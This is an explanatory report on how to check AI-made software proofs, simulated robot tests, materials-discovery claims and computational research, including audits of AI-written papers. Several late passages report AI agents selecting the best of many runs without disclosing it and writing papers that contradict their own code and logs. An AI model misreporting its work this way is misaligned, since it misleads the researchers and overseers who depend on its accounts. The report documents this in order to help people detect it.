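The guarantee is also narrow. "No crash" is a weak specification, since an image decoder that returned a blank picture for every file would satisfy it. An entry point may exercise only part of its library. The proofs assume a single-threaded program with a fixed memory budget, running on a RISC-V processor under a simplified model of Linux. Most computers use other processors, for which a compiler produces different instructions.

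The success rate can't be calculated from the figure of 123 libraries either, because Anthropic is also publishing specifications for targets that Claude could not prove, and EconoTimes doesn't report how many there were. It also doesn't report the computing cost, so the cost per library can't be compared with seL4's 20 person-years. The two projects also proved very different things. seL4's proof covers everything its specification requires of the kernel, which is far more than the absence of crashes.

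Verifying a program's machine instructions rather than its source code removes the need to trust that the compiler translated the program correctly. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives this reason for verifying programs for x86, the type of processor in most desktop computers and servers. Working on compiled programs also allows one method to cover programs written in many languages.

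Google DeepMind has done the same for a compiled version of Signal's encryption library on Arm processors, the type used in most phones. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, AI agents first defined in Lean how the processor and operating system behave. They then wrote about 1.2 million lines on the mathematics of the encryption and 5.3 million to connect it with the machine instructions. The proof shows that the library computes what its specification requires, a much stronger property than not crashing. The agents flagged 1% of the codebase for people to review, which is about 65,000 lines if "codebase" means the Lean code.

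### Faults outside the proof

An attacker can still try the parts of Signal that DeepMind's proof doesn't cover, or the phone the app runs on, so Tom's Hardware goes too far in concluding from the proof that "Signal is safe". A smaller program called lean-zip shows in detail how verified software can fail outside what its proof covers.

Ten AI agents built lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved it correct. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing the result returns the original. Like the encoding rule in property-based tests, this theorem is weak by itself, because a program that leaves the data unchanged would satisfy it. It also covers only files that lean-zip's own compressor produced, although people often open archives made by strangers. Other proofs in the project cover parts of the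 compression format.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a 2026 blog post, describes how a programmer had Claude attack lean-zip. The programmer first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't give up on code it knew to be verified. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, totaling nearly 106 million executions, and found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it did find two bugs elsewhere.

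The first was in the part that reads ZIP archives, for which nobody had written any theorems. An archive records the size of each compressed file, and lean-zip requested that much memory without checking it against the archive's actual size. A 156-byte archive could list a file size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), and the program crashed when it ran out of memory. The standard unzip program checks the size first.

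The second bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime requested n + 24, using the extra 24 for its own records. On a 64-bit computer, sizes wrap around to zero after 2^64 − 1, so if an archive gave that number as its size, adding 24 produced 23. The runtime then reserved 23 bytes but let the program read far more data into them, an error that attackers can sometimes use to take control of a program. The bug was in every version of Lean up to then, and every proof about a compiled Lean program had relied on the runtime working. It didn't make Lean accept false proofs, because the runtime is separate from the proof kernel.

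The first fault was a missing specification, and the second was in the trusted base. A proof that the whole compiled program never crashes, of the kind Anthropic and Theorem produced, should have exposed both, because it would have had to cover the archive reader and the runtime. Similarly, in 2011 testers found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end but none in the optimisation stages that its proofs covered.

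Users may find it hard to tell what a proof covers. Libcrux, a formally verified cryptographic library, gave wrong outputs because of a bug in one of its internal components. Its developers stressed that the bug was in this lower layer, but Symbolic Software (2026) criticises them, replying that the distinction made no difference to anyone whose data the library had corrupted. A week later, Karthikeyan Bhargavan of Cryspen, the company behind libcrux, wrote that it had begun revising its documentation to state its guarantees more clearly. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) recommends stating what a proof covers, against which specification and on what assumptions.

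A proof can also miss errors when it concerns a model of the program instead of its code, because the model may not match the code. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, warn that a language model asked to formalise a program may leave out an error path, and the proofs will still succeed. In one test they describe, Claude had to write a formal model of etcd, a database that keeps copies of its records on several computers. Claude's model passed every check, but it was essentially the textbook version of Raft, the method such computers use to agree, and had little to do with etcd's code. The formal models that leading AI models wrote in this test scored nearly 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the real program.

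A proof about a model can still be useful. When its system's design was only a written document, the blockchain company Category Labs began proving that users could always pay their fees. The company's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports that the first design fault appeared within weeks, before anyone had written the code. The company later proved that the finished C++ function matched the model.

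Where such a proof would take too much work, Tolmach and Klaus suggest differential testing of the model against the program. FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and its collaborators that proves which language model produced a reply, leaves part of this checking to its users. The team does not promise that its paper, Lean protocol and running code match, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

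### Time, concurrency and the physical world

The proof of the summing program shows that the loop ends but not how long it takes. A version that took a year would have the same proof. A program's running time can also reveal secrets. If a program compares a password letter by letter and stops at the first mismatch, its answers are correct, but an attacker who measures how long each refusal takes can work out the password one letter at a time. A specification can forbid this by requiring the program to execute the same instructions whatever the secret is. Even then, the actual running time depends on processor details that most formal models omit.

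A proof about a concurrent program, in which several parts run at once, must cover every order in which their steps can occur. Suppose two threads each add 1 to a shared counter that starts at 0. If both read the 0 before either writes its result, the counter ends at 1 instead of 2. Two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways. Iris avoids checking these one by one by tracking which thread may use which piece of memory. Aria also proved 217 lemmas about Rust's standard libraries, many of which concern locks and other tools for sharing data between threads, so AI can write proofs of this kind.

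Somebody still has to decide what to prove. For a queue that several threads use, Tolmach and Klaus ask whether items must come out in the order they went in, whether a request for memory can fail, and which operations are indivisible. If a proof makes the wrong assumption about which operations are indivisible, Lean may accept it even though it doesn't describe how the computer behaves.

Physical systems add assumptions that no one can prove. Will Wilson, who runs the software-testing company Antithesis and so has an interest in the matter, points out in Inc. Russia's report that a proof doesn't protect against hardware faults or users' mistakes. Antithesis spent millions of dollars on formal verification, and its own tests then found more faults in the verified code.

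A proof can show that a car's software applies the brakes whenever a sensor reports an obstacle within 20 metres. The car could still hit the obstacle, because a dirty sensor may report nothing and a car on worn tyres may need 30 metres to stop. A proof can include a stopping distance as an assumption, but that distance has to come from measurements.

### Whether verification will become mainstream

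Kleppmann (December 2025) argued in *Prediction* that AI would make formal verification mainstream, because language models would reduce the cost of proofs and the large volume of AI-written code would increase the need for them. Kleppmann would much rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have people review it. A model that writes an invalid proof does little harm, because the proof checker rejects it and the model tries again.

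The first of these arguments has held up very well in the year since. The last argument is right about the proof, apart from rare bugs in the proof checker's kernel, but the checker doesn't reject a specification that leaves out half of what the user wanted.

The main objection is that most everyday software has no stable specification. The owner of an online shop may change the discount rules every week and discover what the returns page should do only after customers complain. Metz argues in *Cyber Defence* that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use the software. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* found that, even in a well-defined field, writing clear definitions and theorem statements was harder than writing the proofs and took up most of people's time.

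Changing requirements are a problem for tests too, and programmers cope by updating the tests. Proofs are more fragile, because a change to the code can break one even if the program behaves exactly as before. This fragility used to be a strong reason not to attempt a proof, but it matters less if an AI system can repair the proof overnight. A person still has to review any change to the specification.

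Some requirements also stay the same when others change. The shop should never show one customer's orders to another, whatever the discount rules are. Nearly every program should avoid crashing, which is why one specification could serve for 239 entry points. According to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, memory-safety bugs account for 70% of all security vulnerabilities. That figure fits what Microsoft and Google have reported for large products in C and C++. But much everyday software is written in languages such as Python and JavaScript, which already prevent most of these errors, so proving memory safety would add little for the shop's website.

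Writing down a single rule that the code must follow can help find bugs even without a formal proof. Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos 5 model old versions of four libraries containing 21 known bugs and asked it to argue informally that the code was correct, so that a bug would show up where the argument failed. The model found eight of the bugs when it had only the code, and all 21 when Anthropic also supplied the rule that each bug broke (Help Net Security, *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, 2026). This comparison makes the method look more effective than it would be in practice, because a team looking for unknown bugs can't know which of its many rules the code breaks. Still, the model evidently missed many of the bugs because it lacked the rules.

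On this evidence, Kleppmann's prediction looks sound for encryption, compression, file readers, compilers and operating-system kernels, where specifications are fairly stable and one bug can affect millions of people. For most business software, proofs of a few fixed rules seem much more likely than a proof of the whole program. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the verification company Proofcraft, warn in Inc. Russia's report that developers may feel falsely secure if AI writes the specifications as well. Verification can also slow a team down, even when the specification is stable. Apple has verified a cryptographic library, but its engineers have to be cautious about updating it because the audits take so long.

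## Trying designs and robot policies in simulation

Much of what people want to know about an AI-made design, such as a car's stopping distance, has to be measured. Real trials are slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. A *simulator* is a program that predicts their results, so a team can try thousands of designs and build only a few. The predictions never match reality perfectly, and engineers call the difference the *simulation-to-reality gap*.

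### Why test drives are not enough

In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death, by the 3/n rule. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated that this would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

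Measuring the death rate takes even longer than putting a limit on it. To estimate it to within 20%, the company would need to observe about 96 deaths. At human drivers' death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars.

A fleet of 10,000 cars could drive the 275 million miles in under seven weeks, but that would put that many cars of unknown safety on public roads. The result would also apply only to the software version tested, because an update could change how safely the cars drive. Test drives are more practical for measuring common outcomes such as injuries. Police and hospitals record about 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match that rate.

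### Checking the simulator

A simulator needs checking before anyone can use it to check something else:

1. Confirm that the program solves its own equations correctly.
2. Compare its predictions with measurements.
3. State the range of conditions that the comparison covered.
4. Run many cases, including rare ones.
5. Test a sample of the results in reality.

A falling ball illustrates the first three steps. Without air, a dropped ball falls 4.905 metres in one second. A simple simulator divides the second into short intervals and moves the ball at the speed it had when each interval began. It predicts 4.41 metres with intervals of 0.1 seconds and 4.66 metres with intervals of 0.05 seconds. Halving the interval halves the error, as it should for this method. If the error stayed the same, the program would have a bug.

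If a simulator's equations leave out air resistance, even a perfect solution would be wrong for a falling table-tennis ball. Only measurements can reveal this error. A team that checks the simulator against steel balls dropped from a table should report which balls and heights it used, since the comparison reveals little about lighter balls or longer falls. AI-made designs often differ from anything people have built before, so they can easily fall outside the tested range.

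Rare cases need special treatment because a simulator that samples ordinary trips will hardly ever produce them. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van on one trip in 10,000. A team can make this happen in every simulated run. If the car hits the pedestrian in 2% of these runs, the estimate is 0.02 ÷ 10,000, or two such collisions per million trips. The one-in-10,000 rate still has to come from data on real roads. If the true rate is one in 1,000, the estimate is ten times too low. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* that errors of this kind can bias safety guarantees for self-driving cars.

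A team can also use a simulator to look for dangerous behaviour without estimating how often it occurs. Google DeepMind did this in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) by editing pictures of a robot's workspace to add hazards. In one simulated run, the robot closed a laptop without first moving a pair of scissors. The researchers recreated such scenes with real props and saw the same unsafe behaviour. A simulator doesn't have to be very accurate for this purpose, because real tests can identify false alarms. But finding no unsafe behaviour in simulation would be weak evidence that the robot is safe.

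### How well simulated robots match real ones

A robot *policy* is the program that chooses the robot's movements from its camera images. Researchers usually judge a simulator by running several policies both in simulation and on a real robot, then reporting two numbers. The *Pearson correlation*, r, is 1 if the simulated and real success rates lie on a rising straight line. The *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV) measures ranking errors. For each policy, researchers find the largest difference in real success rate between it and any other policy that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, then average these differences over all the policies.

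| | Real success | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Policy 2 | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| Policy 3 | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| r | | 1 | 0.5 |
| MMRV | | 0 | 0.13 |

Simulator A has perfect scores, although every prediction is 20 points too low. It could help a team choose the best policy, but not decide whether that policy is good enough to use.

Simulators that rely on programmed physics have had mixed results. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025), a standard simulator had a correlation of only 0.24 with real results for routing a rope and 0.65 for pushing a T-shaped block. In *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached an average correlation of 0.9 by building each simulated scene from a short video scan of a real one and by briefly training each policy on simulated examples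 before the test, so that it could handle the simulated images. A team that does this but deploys the original policy has tested a slightly different program from the one it will use.

*DREAM* (2026) also reconstructs real scenes. It ranked three policies correctly on both tasks, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99, but its simulated success rates were mostly 7 to 14 points too low. A random guess would rank three policies correctly one time in six.

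Other simulators are video models. They learn from recordings to generate what a robot's cameras would show after each movement, so nobody has to program the physics. Google DeepMind compared one with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a policy on five tasks. The simulator ranked the versions accurately but predicted success rates that were too low. Two studies found the opposite bias. The simulator in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) predicted success rates that were slightly too high, and *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found that its video models made tasks easier than they were in reality, though it had only five real trials per policy and task. A team therefore can't apply the same correction to every video simulator.

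Contact with objects is a common source of error. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) reports that its model reproduced the movements of robot arms well but did poorly when the arms touched things. In one of Google DeepMind's videos, an object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports that a baseline video model showed failed grasps as successes. Further training reduced the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 points, although the researchers measured this against another simulator instead of real robots.

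The most recent correlations are very high. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports 0.989 across eight policies, using about 100 hours on a single high-end AI chip. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 across six policies and 540 trials. In both studies, an AI model judged from the generated videos whether the robot had succeeded, so a wrong verdict could come from either the video or the judge. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* also gave its simulator each policy's whole sequence of actions. These probably came from the matching real sessions, in which case the simulations could not have replaced those sessions.

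Six or eight policies are also a small sample, and a correlation can be high just because some policies are much better than others. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a new one that gets into unfamiliar situations. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reviewed about 150 ways of checking robot behaviour and concluded that the fewer resources a check needs and the more readily available it is, the less its result reveals about the task.

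### Correcting a simulator with a few real trials

A team can correct a simulator's average error with a few real trials if it also simulates the same cases. Suppose a robot succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated trials. In another 50 cases, the team runs both a real and a simulated trial, and the robot succeeds in 66% of the real ones and 78% of the simulated ones. The simulator overestimated the success rate by 12 percentage points on these pairs, so the corrected estimate is 80 − 12 = 68%.

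In general, let f be a simulated outcome and Y a real one, with 1 for success and 0 for failure:

- estimate = average of f over N simulated trials + average of (Y − f) over n pairs
- variance of the estimate = Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n

The estimate is right on average, even if the simulator is badly biased, as long as the pairs are a random sample of the cases the team cares about. Fifty pairs drawn only from easy cases would give the wrong correction.

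The method saves real trials only if its estimate has a lower variance than Var(Y)/n, the variance from real trials alone. Running more simulations shrinks Var(f)/N toward zero but doesn't change the other term, Var(Y − f)/n, where Var(Y − f) = Var(Y) + Var(f) − 2Cov(Y, f). Even with unlimited simulations, then, the method beats real trials alone only if 2Cov(Y, f) is greater than Var(f). The covariance is large when the simulated robot tends to succeed and fail in the same cases as the real one.

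In the example, 66% and 78% could come from pairs that mostly agree or from pairs that often disagree. The table gives the standard error, the typical size of the random error in the estimate.

| | Standard error | Real trials needed for the same precision without simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 50 real trials alone | 6.7 points | 50 |
| 50 pairs, 8 of which disagree | 5.5 points | 73 |
| 50 pairs, 20 of which disagree | 8.9 points | 29 |

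The method helps here only if at most 10 of the 50 pairs disagree, so with 20 disagreements the team would do better to ignore the simulator.

The correction saves real trials only if the simulator can, to some extent, predict the outcomes of individual trials. The high correlations in the previous section don't show that it can, because they compare average success rates across policies. A simulator could correctly predict that one policy succeeds 80% of the time and another 40% without predicting which trials fail.

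Badithela and colleagues tested a version of this method, which they call SureSim, on a robot arm that picked up toy kitchen items and other objects. They gave partial credit for partly completed tasks and used 60 pairs in each experiment:

| Policy | Correlation within pairs | Var(Y) | Var(Y − f) | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on one task | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
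| General policy, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| General policy, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

Based on the variances alone, SureSim should have cut the number of real trials for the single-task policy by nearly half. The actual reduction was smaller, partly because SureSim uses wider confidence intervals so that they hold for small samples without assuming any particular distribution of scores. The researchers drew up to 50,000 simulated trials from their collection but gained almost nothing after the first 5,000. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same kind of correction for robot tasks that require fine movements.

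SureSim saved nothing in the third experiment because the real robot scored 98% on average, which left little variation for the simulator to predict. The problem would be much worse for a driverless car that fails once in a million trips. Fifty real trips would almost certainly include no failures, so the correction could not reveal that the simulator had missed a cause of fatal crashes.

### How a search finds a simulator's errors

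A simulator that is accurate on average can still be badly wrong about the design it ranks highest. Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 brackets that can each hold 100 kilograms, and the simulator's predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 kilograms. The bracket with the highest prediction will typically appear to hold about 132 kilograms, because choosing the highest prediction means choosing the largest overestimate.

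The team has to test the winning bracket itself, because the simulation's average error on 50 brackets chosen at random would be close to zero, and real tests of those brackets would not reveal the problem. Systematic errors are harder to avoid, because a search can find the same one repeatedly. If a video simulator shows near misses as successful grasps, a search for the highest simulated success rate may favour a policy that nearly picks things up.

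A simulation can mislead when its model doesn't capture part of a design, as a documented case from materials science shows. In some crystals, called *disordered*, atoms of two metals share the same set of positions at random. The usual computer calculations can't easily represent this randomness, so they give each metal its own fixed positions. The resulting *ordered* crystal can look like a new material even when chemists have known the disordered one for decades.

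Researchers used MatterGen, a Microsoft model that generates crystal structures, to design a very hard compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen. They made a disordered version and presented it as new. Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, reanalysed their data and found that the material was essentially a compound first reported in 1971. That compound was in MatterGen's training data and resists compression slightly better than the supposedly new one (181 gigapascals compared with 169).

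Nobody had reported the exact proportions of the metals before, but Juelsholt argues that this doesn't make the material new, because chemists already knew the proportions could vary. One compound isn't enough to show how often MatterGen makes this mistake, or whether its search favoured it. But the case shows that a faulty representation can pass through both the design stage and the novelty check. MatterGen's developers knew about the problem of disorder and had tried to deal with it.

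### The A-Lab claims

Making a material and measuring it should expose a bad prediction, but only if somebody analyses the measurements properly. In November 2023, researchers at Berkeley reported that their automated laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 new materials out of 58 targets in 17 days. Robots mixed and heated powders, then measured how the products scattered X-rays, which gives a pattern of peaks that depends on how the atoms are arranged. Software compared each pattern with the predicted one to decide whether the material had formed.

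Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, reanalysed the results, including two materials that the laboratory had made with human help. They concluded that none was new. They found at least one error in 35 of the 36 samples in which the target supposedly made up more than half of the product:

| Error | Samples affected, out of 36 |
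|---|---|
| The model fitted the X-ray data very poorly | 18 |
| The analysis used a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing showed that the metals were ordered, and a disordered version was already known | 24 |
| The compound was already known in the predicted form | 3 |

Five of the compounds were probably variants of Naples yellow, a pigment that the ancient Egyptians used. For one of these, the predicted and known structures have almost identical X-ray patterns, so the A-Lab's measurement could not have distinguished them. The measurement could have distinguished the two structures for a compound of magnesium, nickel and oxygen, because the predicted one would have produced an extra peak at an angle of about 21 degrees. The data did not contain that peak.

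The A-Lab's software looked for evidence that its target was present without properly ruling out other explanations. Leeman and colleagues recommend first trying to explain the X-ray pattern with every known material that could plausibly be in the sample, including leftover ingredients. Researchers should claim a new material only if it explains the data better than these alternatives. If X-ray data can't distinguish between them, researchers need another kind of measurement.

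The A-Lab's leader, Gerbrand Ceder, defended the results in December 2023. According to Chemistry World, he agreed that a human could analyse the samples better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. In January 2026, *Nature* published an *Author Correction* in which Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that "new" had meant new to the prediction system, not necessarily to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and reanalysed the other 40 reported successes by hand. They upheld 36 and found four inconclusive, which reduces the success rate from 71% to 63%. The paper's title no longer calls the materials "novel".

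Peer reviewers assessed this reanalysis, but it doesn't fully settle the disagreement with Leeman and colleagues. The two groups may have been answering somewhat different questions. A sample with the right elements and basic structure, but no evidence of the predicted ordering, could count as a successful synthesis without being evidence for a new material.

Ceder's group has since built *Dara* (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, 2025), a tool that looks for rival explanations of an X-ray pattern. It tries combinations of known materials (up to five by default), fits each promising combination to the pattern and keeps all that fit well. If several remain, a person chooses between them or orders further measurements.

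In *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026), an automated laboratory used Dara but always accepted the best-fitting explanation, which gave up part of this protection. The researchers later inspected all the patterns by hand and found that Dara had identified the main materials correctly in every one, but had missed some minor impurities and sometimes used several materials to explain a single peak.

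Identifying materials automatically remains difficult even when a sample contains only one. *MatDiffract* (2026) tested JADE, a widely used commercial program, on 875 measured patterns, with the elements present supplied. JADE's first choice was correct for 68.7% of the patterns, and the right answer was among its first ten choices for 83.1%. For the other 16.9%, a person choosing from those ten would have had no correct option.

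## Rerunning an analysis with its original data and code

Outside researchers could dispute the A-Lab's claims because they had its X-ray measurements. When a study is entirely computational, a checker with its data and code can go further and rerun the whole analysis.

### Rerun, rebuild and replication

Suppose a study of 2,000 households finds that those near a paved road earn 12% more than the rest. The table shows three ways to check this finding.

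| Check | Data | Code | What agreement suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Original | Original | The 12% came from this code and this data |
| Rebuild | Original | New, written from the study's description | The original code does what the description says |
| Replication | New households | Original or new | The finding holds beyond the first 2,000 households |

A rerun usually takes less work than other kinds of replication, because nobody has to collect data or write an analysis. AI agents can now write the new code needed to rebuild an analysis, but if the results differ from the original, the difference takes longer to explain than in a rerun, because either version could be wrong.

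Papers use the word "replication" in different ways. Xu and Yang's *Scaling Reproducibility* (2026) calls its procedure "full-paper replication", although it runs the original code on the original data. The political scientist Gary King used "replication" in 1995 for both reruns and new studies, and researchers still call a published bundle of code and data a "replication package". Anyone who reads that a result "replicated" should check whether it was tested on new data.

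### One pipeline, step by step

Xu and Yang built a pipeline that tries to reproduce every coefficient in a paper's main regression tables. A regression coefficient estimates how much an outcome changes with some factor, such as income with distance from a road. The pipeline works as follows:

1. *Fetch the materials.* It looks in the paper for a link to the replication package and downloads the package from a public archive.
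2. *Recreate the software environment.* It installs missing add-ons, replaces file paths that exist only on the author's computer, and disables commands that wait for somebody to press a key.
3. *Run everything.* It runs all the scripts, which may be in Stata, R or Python.
4. *Log every estimate.* It adds instructions to the code so that each regression saves its coefficients, standard errors and sample size.
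5. *Match the estimates to the published tables.* A paper is "fully reproducible" if every coefficient matches, and "largely reproducible" if more than 80% do.
6. *Repair and try again.* If 80% or fewer match, the pipeline looks for a fault it can fix, and makes at most three attempts.

For one paper on vote buying in Colombia, the pipeline ran 25 scripts and matched 31 of the 35 published coefficients. The other four depended on a survey file that could not be made public. The run took less than four minutes, including some extra statistical tests.

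The matching rule rounds each logged coefficient to the number of decimal places in the published table and then requires it to equal the published value exactly. If the table gives 0.12, a logged value of 0.1249 matches because it rounds to 0.12. A value of 0.1251 rounds to 0.13, so it does not match, although the two logged values differ by only 0.0002.

This rule can also accept a number by coincidence. Suppose the code logs 500 coefficients spread evenly between −1 and 1. An invented number in that range would match at least one of them about 92% of the time if it had two decimal places, but only about 2.5% of the time if it had four. Xu and Yang reduce the risk by letting each logged coefficient match only one published number, which makes a whole table of invented numbers much less likely to pass.

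### Why a language model directs the work but does no arithmetic

In Xu and Yang's pipeline, Claude decides which step to run next, reads the error messages and chooses a repair, while ordinary programs do all the calculations. Replication packages fail in too many ways for a fixed script to handle. About 40% of the kinds of problem that Xu and Yang resolved during development appeared only after they had begun evaluating the pipeline. A language model can often work out what a new error message means.

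The same flexibility would be a drawback in the arithmetic. A language model may give different answers to the same question, and one that can see the published 0.12 might report 0.12 without calculating anything. Each version of the pipeline uses fixed code that always produces the same numbers from the same inputs, and anyone can inspect how it calculated them. A person reviews any new kind of repair Claude proposes before it becomes a permanent part of the pipeline.

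A language model reads the published coefficients from images of the tables. If it misreads a digit, the check will probably produce a false rejection, which a person can resolve by looking at the page.

After a repair, the pipeline may no longer be running the original analysis. Installing a missing add-on changes nothing of substance, but correcting a column name could select the wrong variable. An exact match with the published table is good evidence that the repair was right, unless the pipeline tried so many repairs that one was bound to match. The limit of three attempts reduces that risk. The pipeline repaired packages for ten papers, and nine of them then reproduced in full.

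### Results for 384 political science papers

Xu and Yang sampled 384 papers with 3,382 statistical models from three leading political science journals, taking eight papers per journal for each year from 2010 to 2025. They found no replication package for 109 papers, and another 24 relied on data that the public could not obtain. Of the 251 papers with accessible materials, 237 (94.4%) were fully reproducible.

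Most of the other 14 lacked a file or some code. Xu and Yang traced the problem to published values that differed from the code's output in only one paper, and they attribute four others to limits of the pipeline. The median paper that reached the execution stage took less than ten minutes, and the most complex took about an hour.

The journals adopted rules on sharing data and code in 2015 or 2016. Xu and Yang estimate that 29.6% of papers from before the rules were fully reproducible, compared with 79.8% of later ones, giving more weight to years in which a journal published more papers. Most failures were due to missing materials, so the rise mainly reflects authors posting their files and is weak evidence of whether they became better programmers.

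Xu and Yang attribute most of the improvement to journals that run the code before publication. The *American Journal of Political Science*, which was the first to do so, has the highest reproduction rate, at 84.4%. But the *Journal of Politics* reached 81.2% for 2015–2025, although it began checking only around 2021. Even if every paper since then was reproducible, most of those from the preceding six years must have been too. Requiring authors to deposit their files therefore probably raised the rate considerably, even without checks. Because the comparison is between earlier and later papers, other changes in the field could also have contributed.

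### What a successful rerun can hide

"Fully reproducible" refers only to the coefficients. Xu and Yang did not compare figures, descriptive tables or standard errors. Because standard errors are used to test statistical significance, a paper could be rated fully reproducible even if its significance tests were wrong.

Rerunning an analysis also reproduces any coding mistakes in it. Survey files often use a number such as 999 to mean "no answer". Suppose three people earn 20, 30 and 40 thousand dollars, and a fourth, who didn't answer, is recorded as 999. The average of the real answers is 30, but a script that doesn't remove the 999 gives 272.25 on every run. Most mistakes of this kind are much harder to notice.

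A result can also be free of mistakes but fragile. In the paper on Colombia, the pipeline exactly reproduced all eight estimates that used a particular statistical method. Xu and Yang then recalculated each estimate with one municipality left out at a time and found a weakness that the rerun had not revealed. One estimate, published as −5.64, shrank to −1.96 when a single municipality was left out.

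### What to demand from an AI agent

Political science journals took years to persuade authors to share their materials. With an AI agent, the person who assigns the work can make this a condition from the start, and should ask for:

- *The code*, including the scripts that cleaned the data and produced the tables.
- *The data*, both as the agent received it and after cleaning.
- *The random seeds*, the numbers that start a program's random choices. With the same seed, a program makes the same choices again.
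- *The software environment*, including the version of every package and any trained model the code loads.
- *A log of every run*, including those that failed or that the agent discarded.

The log of discarded runs is the easiest to overlook. Suppose an agent tests a worthless method 20 times, and each test has a 5% chance of producing a "significant" result by accident. The chance that at least one does so is 64%. If the agent reports only that run, its code, data and seed will still reproduce the result exactly. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which agents under evaluation trained many nearly identical models, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all. The system that runs the agent should write the log, because an agent that can edit it can leave runs out.

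*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested whether an AI auditor could detect four kinds of flaw in AI-produced research, including choosing results after seeing them. The auditor did little better than chance with only the finished paper, but much better with the code and logs. Developers of research agents don't always provide these materials. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that automate research, found that developers released code more often than they released what others would need to reproduce the results or verify the claims.

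### Audits of AI-written papers

Several teams have compared AI-written papers with the code and results behind them. For *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues had three coding agents write 117 computer science papers for about $9 each. Two of the researchers inspected every paper and its files. The paper contradicted the files in 5% of cases for OpenAI's Codex, 31% for Anthropic's Claude Code and 77% for Moonshot AI's Kimi Code. The mismatches included results that differed from the recorded output and methods missing from the code.

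An AI reviewer that saw only the text rated Claude Code's papers about as highly as the average human submission to a major conference. When reviewers could also see the code and logs, all three agents' scores fell. Newer models have since replaced the ones the agents used, so the differences between the agents are more useful as a warning that error rates vary widely than for choosing an agent now.

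Rerunning the code misses some mismatches between a report and its code. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 188 AI-generated research projects for *Beyond the Text* but could audit only 96, mostly because the others lacked data or trained models. The audit reproduced the reported results for 33 of the 96, but eight of those had code that contradicted the report. That left 25 projects, about a quarter of those audited, that passed both checks. One report credited an improvement to a technique that the code did not use. Because the code ran without trouble, the error could be found only by comparing the code with the text.

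A rerun can also fail when the report is correct. In another project, the reported score was 32.24 and the rerun gave 30.66. The file that should have contained the trained model was a web page saved under the wrong name. Shen and colleagues' auditing tool rightly recorded this as "blocked" instead of "mismatched", because the missing model might well have produced the reported score.

Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues' *ScientistOne* (2026) audited 75 papers from five automated research systems. When the researchers reran the code, the scores held up in only 42% of the worst system's testable papers. The method described in the paper matched the code in 20% to 80% of papers, depending on the system. The researchers' own system, also called ScientistOne, did better, with correct scores in all 12 papers tested and a matching method in 14 of 15. However, the same researchers designed the audit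 and built the system to meet the standard it measures.

The most demanding of these audits, Lee, Kim and colleagues' *Into the Unknown* (2026), used more recent models. Scientists proposed follow-up studies to 15 of their own papers, and nine AI agents attempted all 15. For each study, the agents had to submit a paper, its code and its logs, and they were told that every number had to trace to a log entry. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed the integrity check. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four, while the other six agents passed on none.

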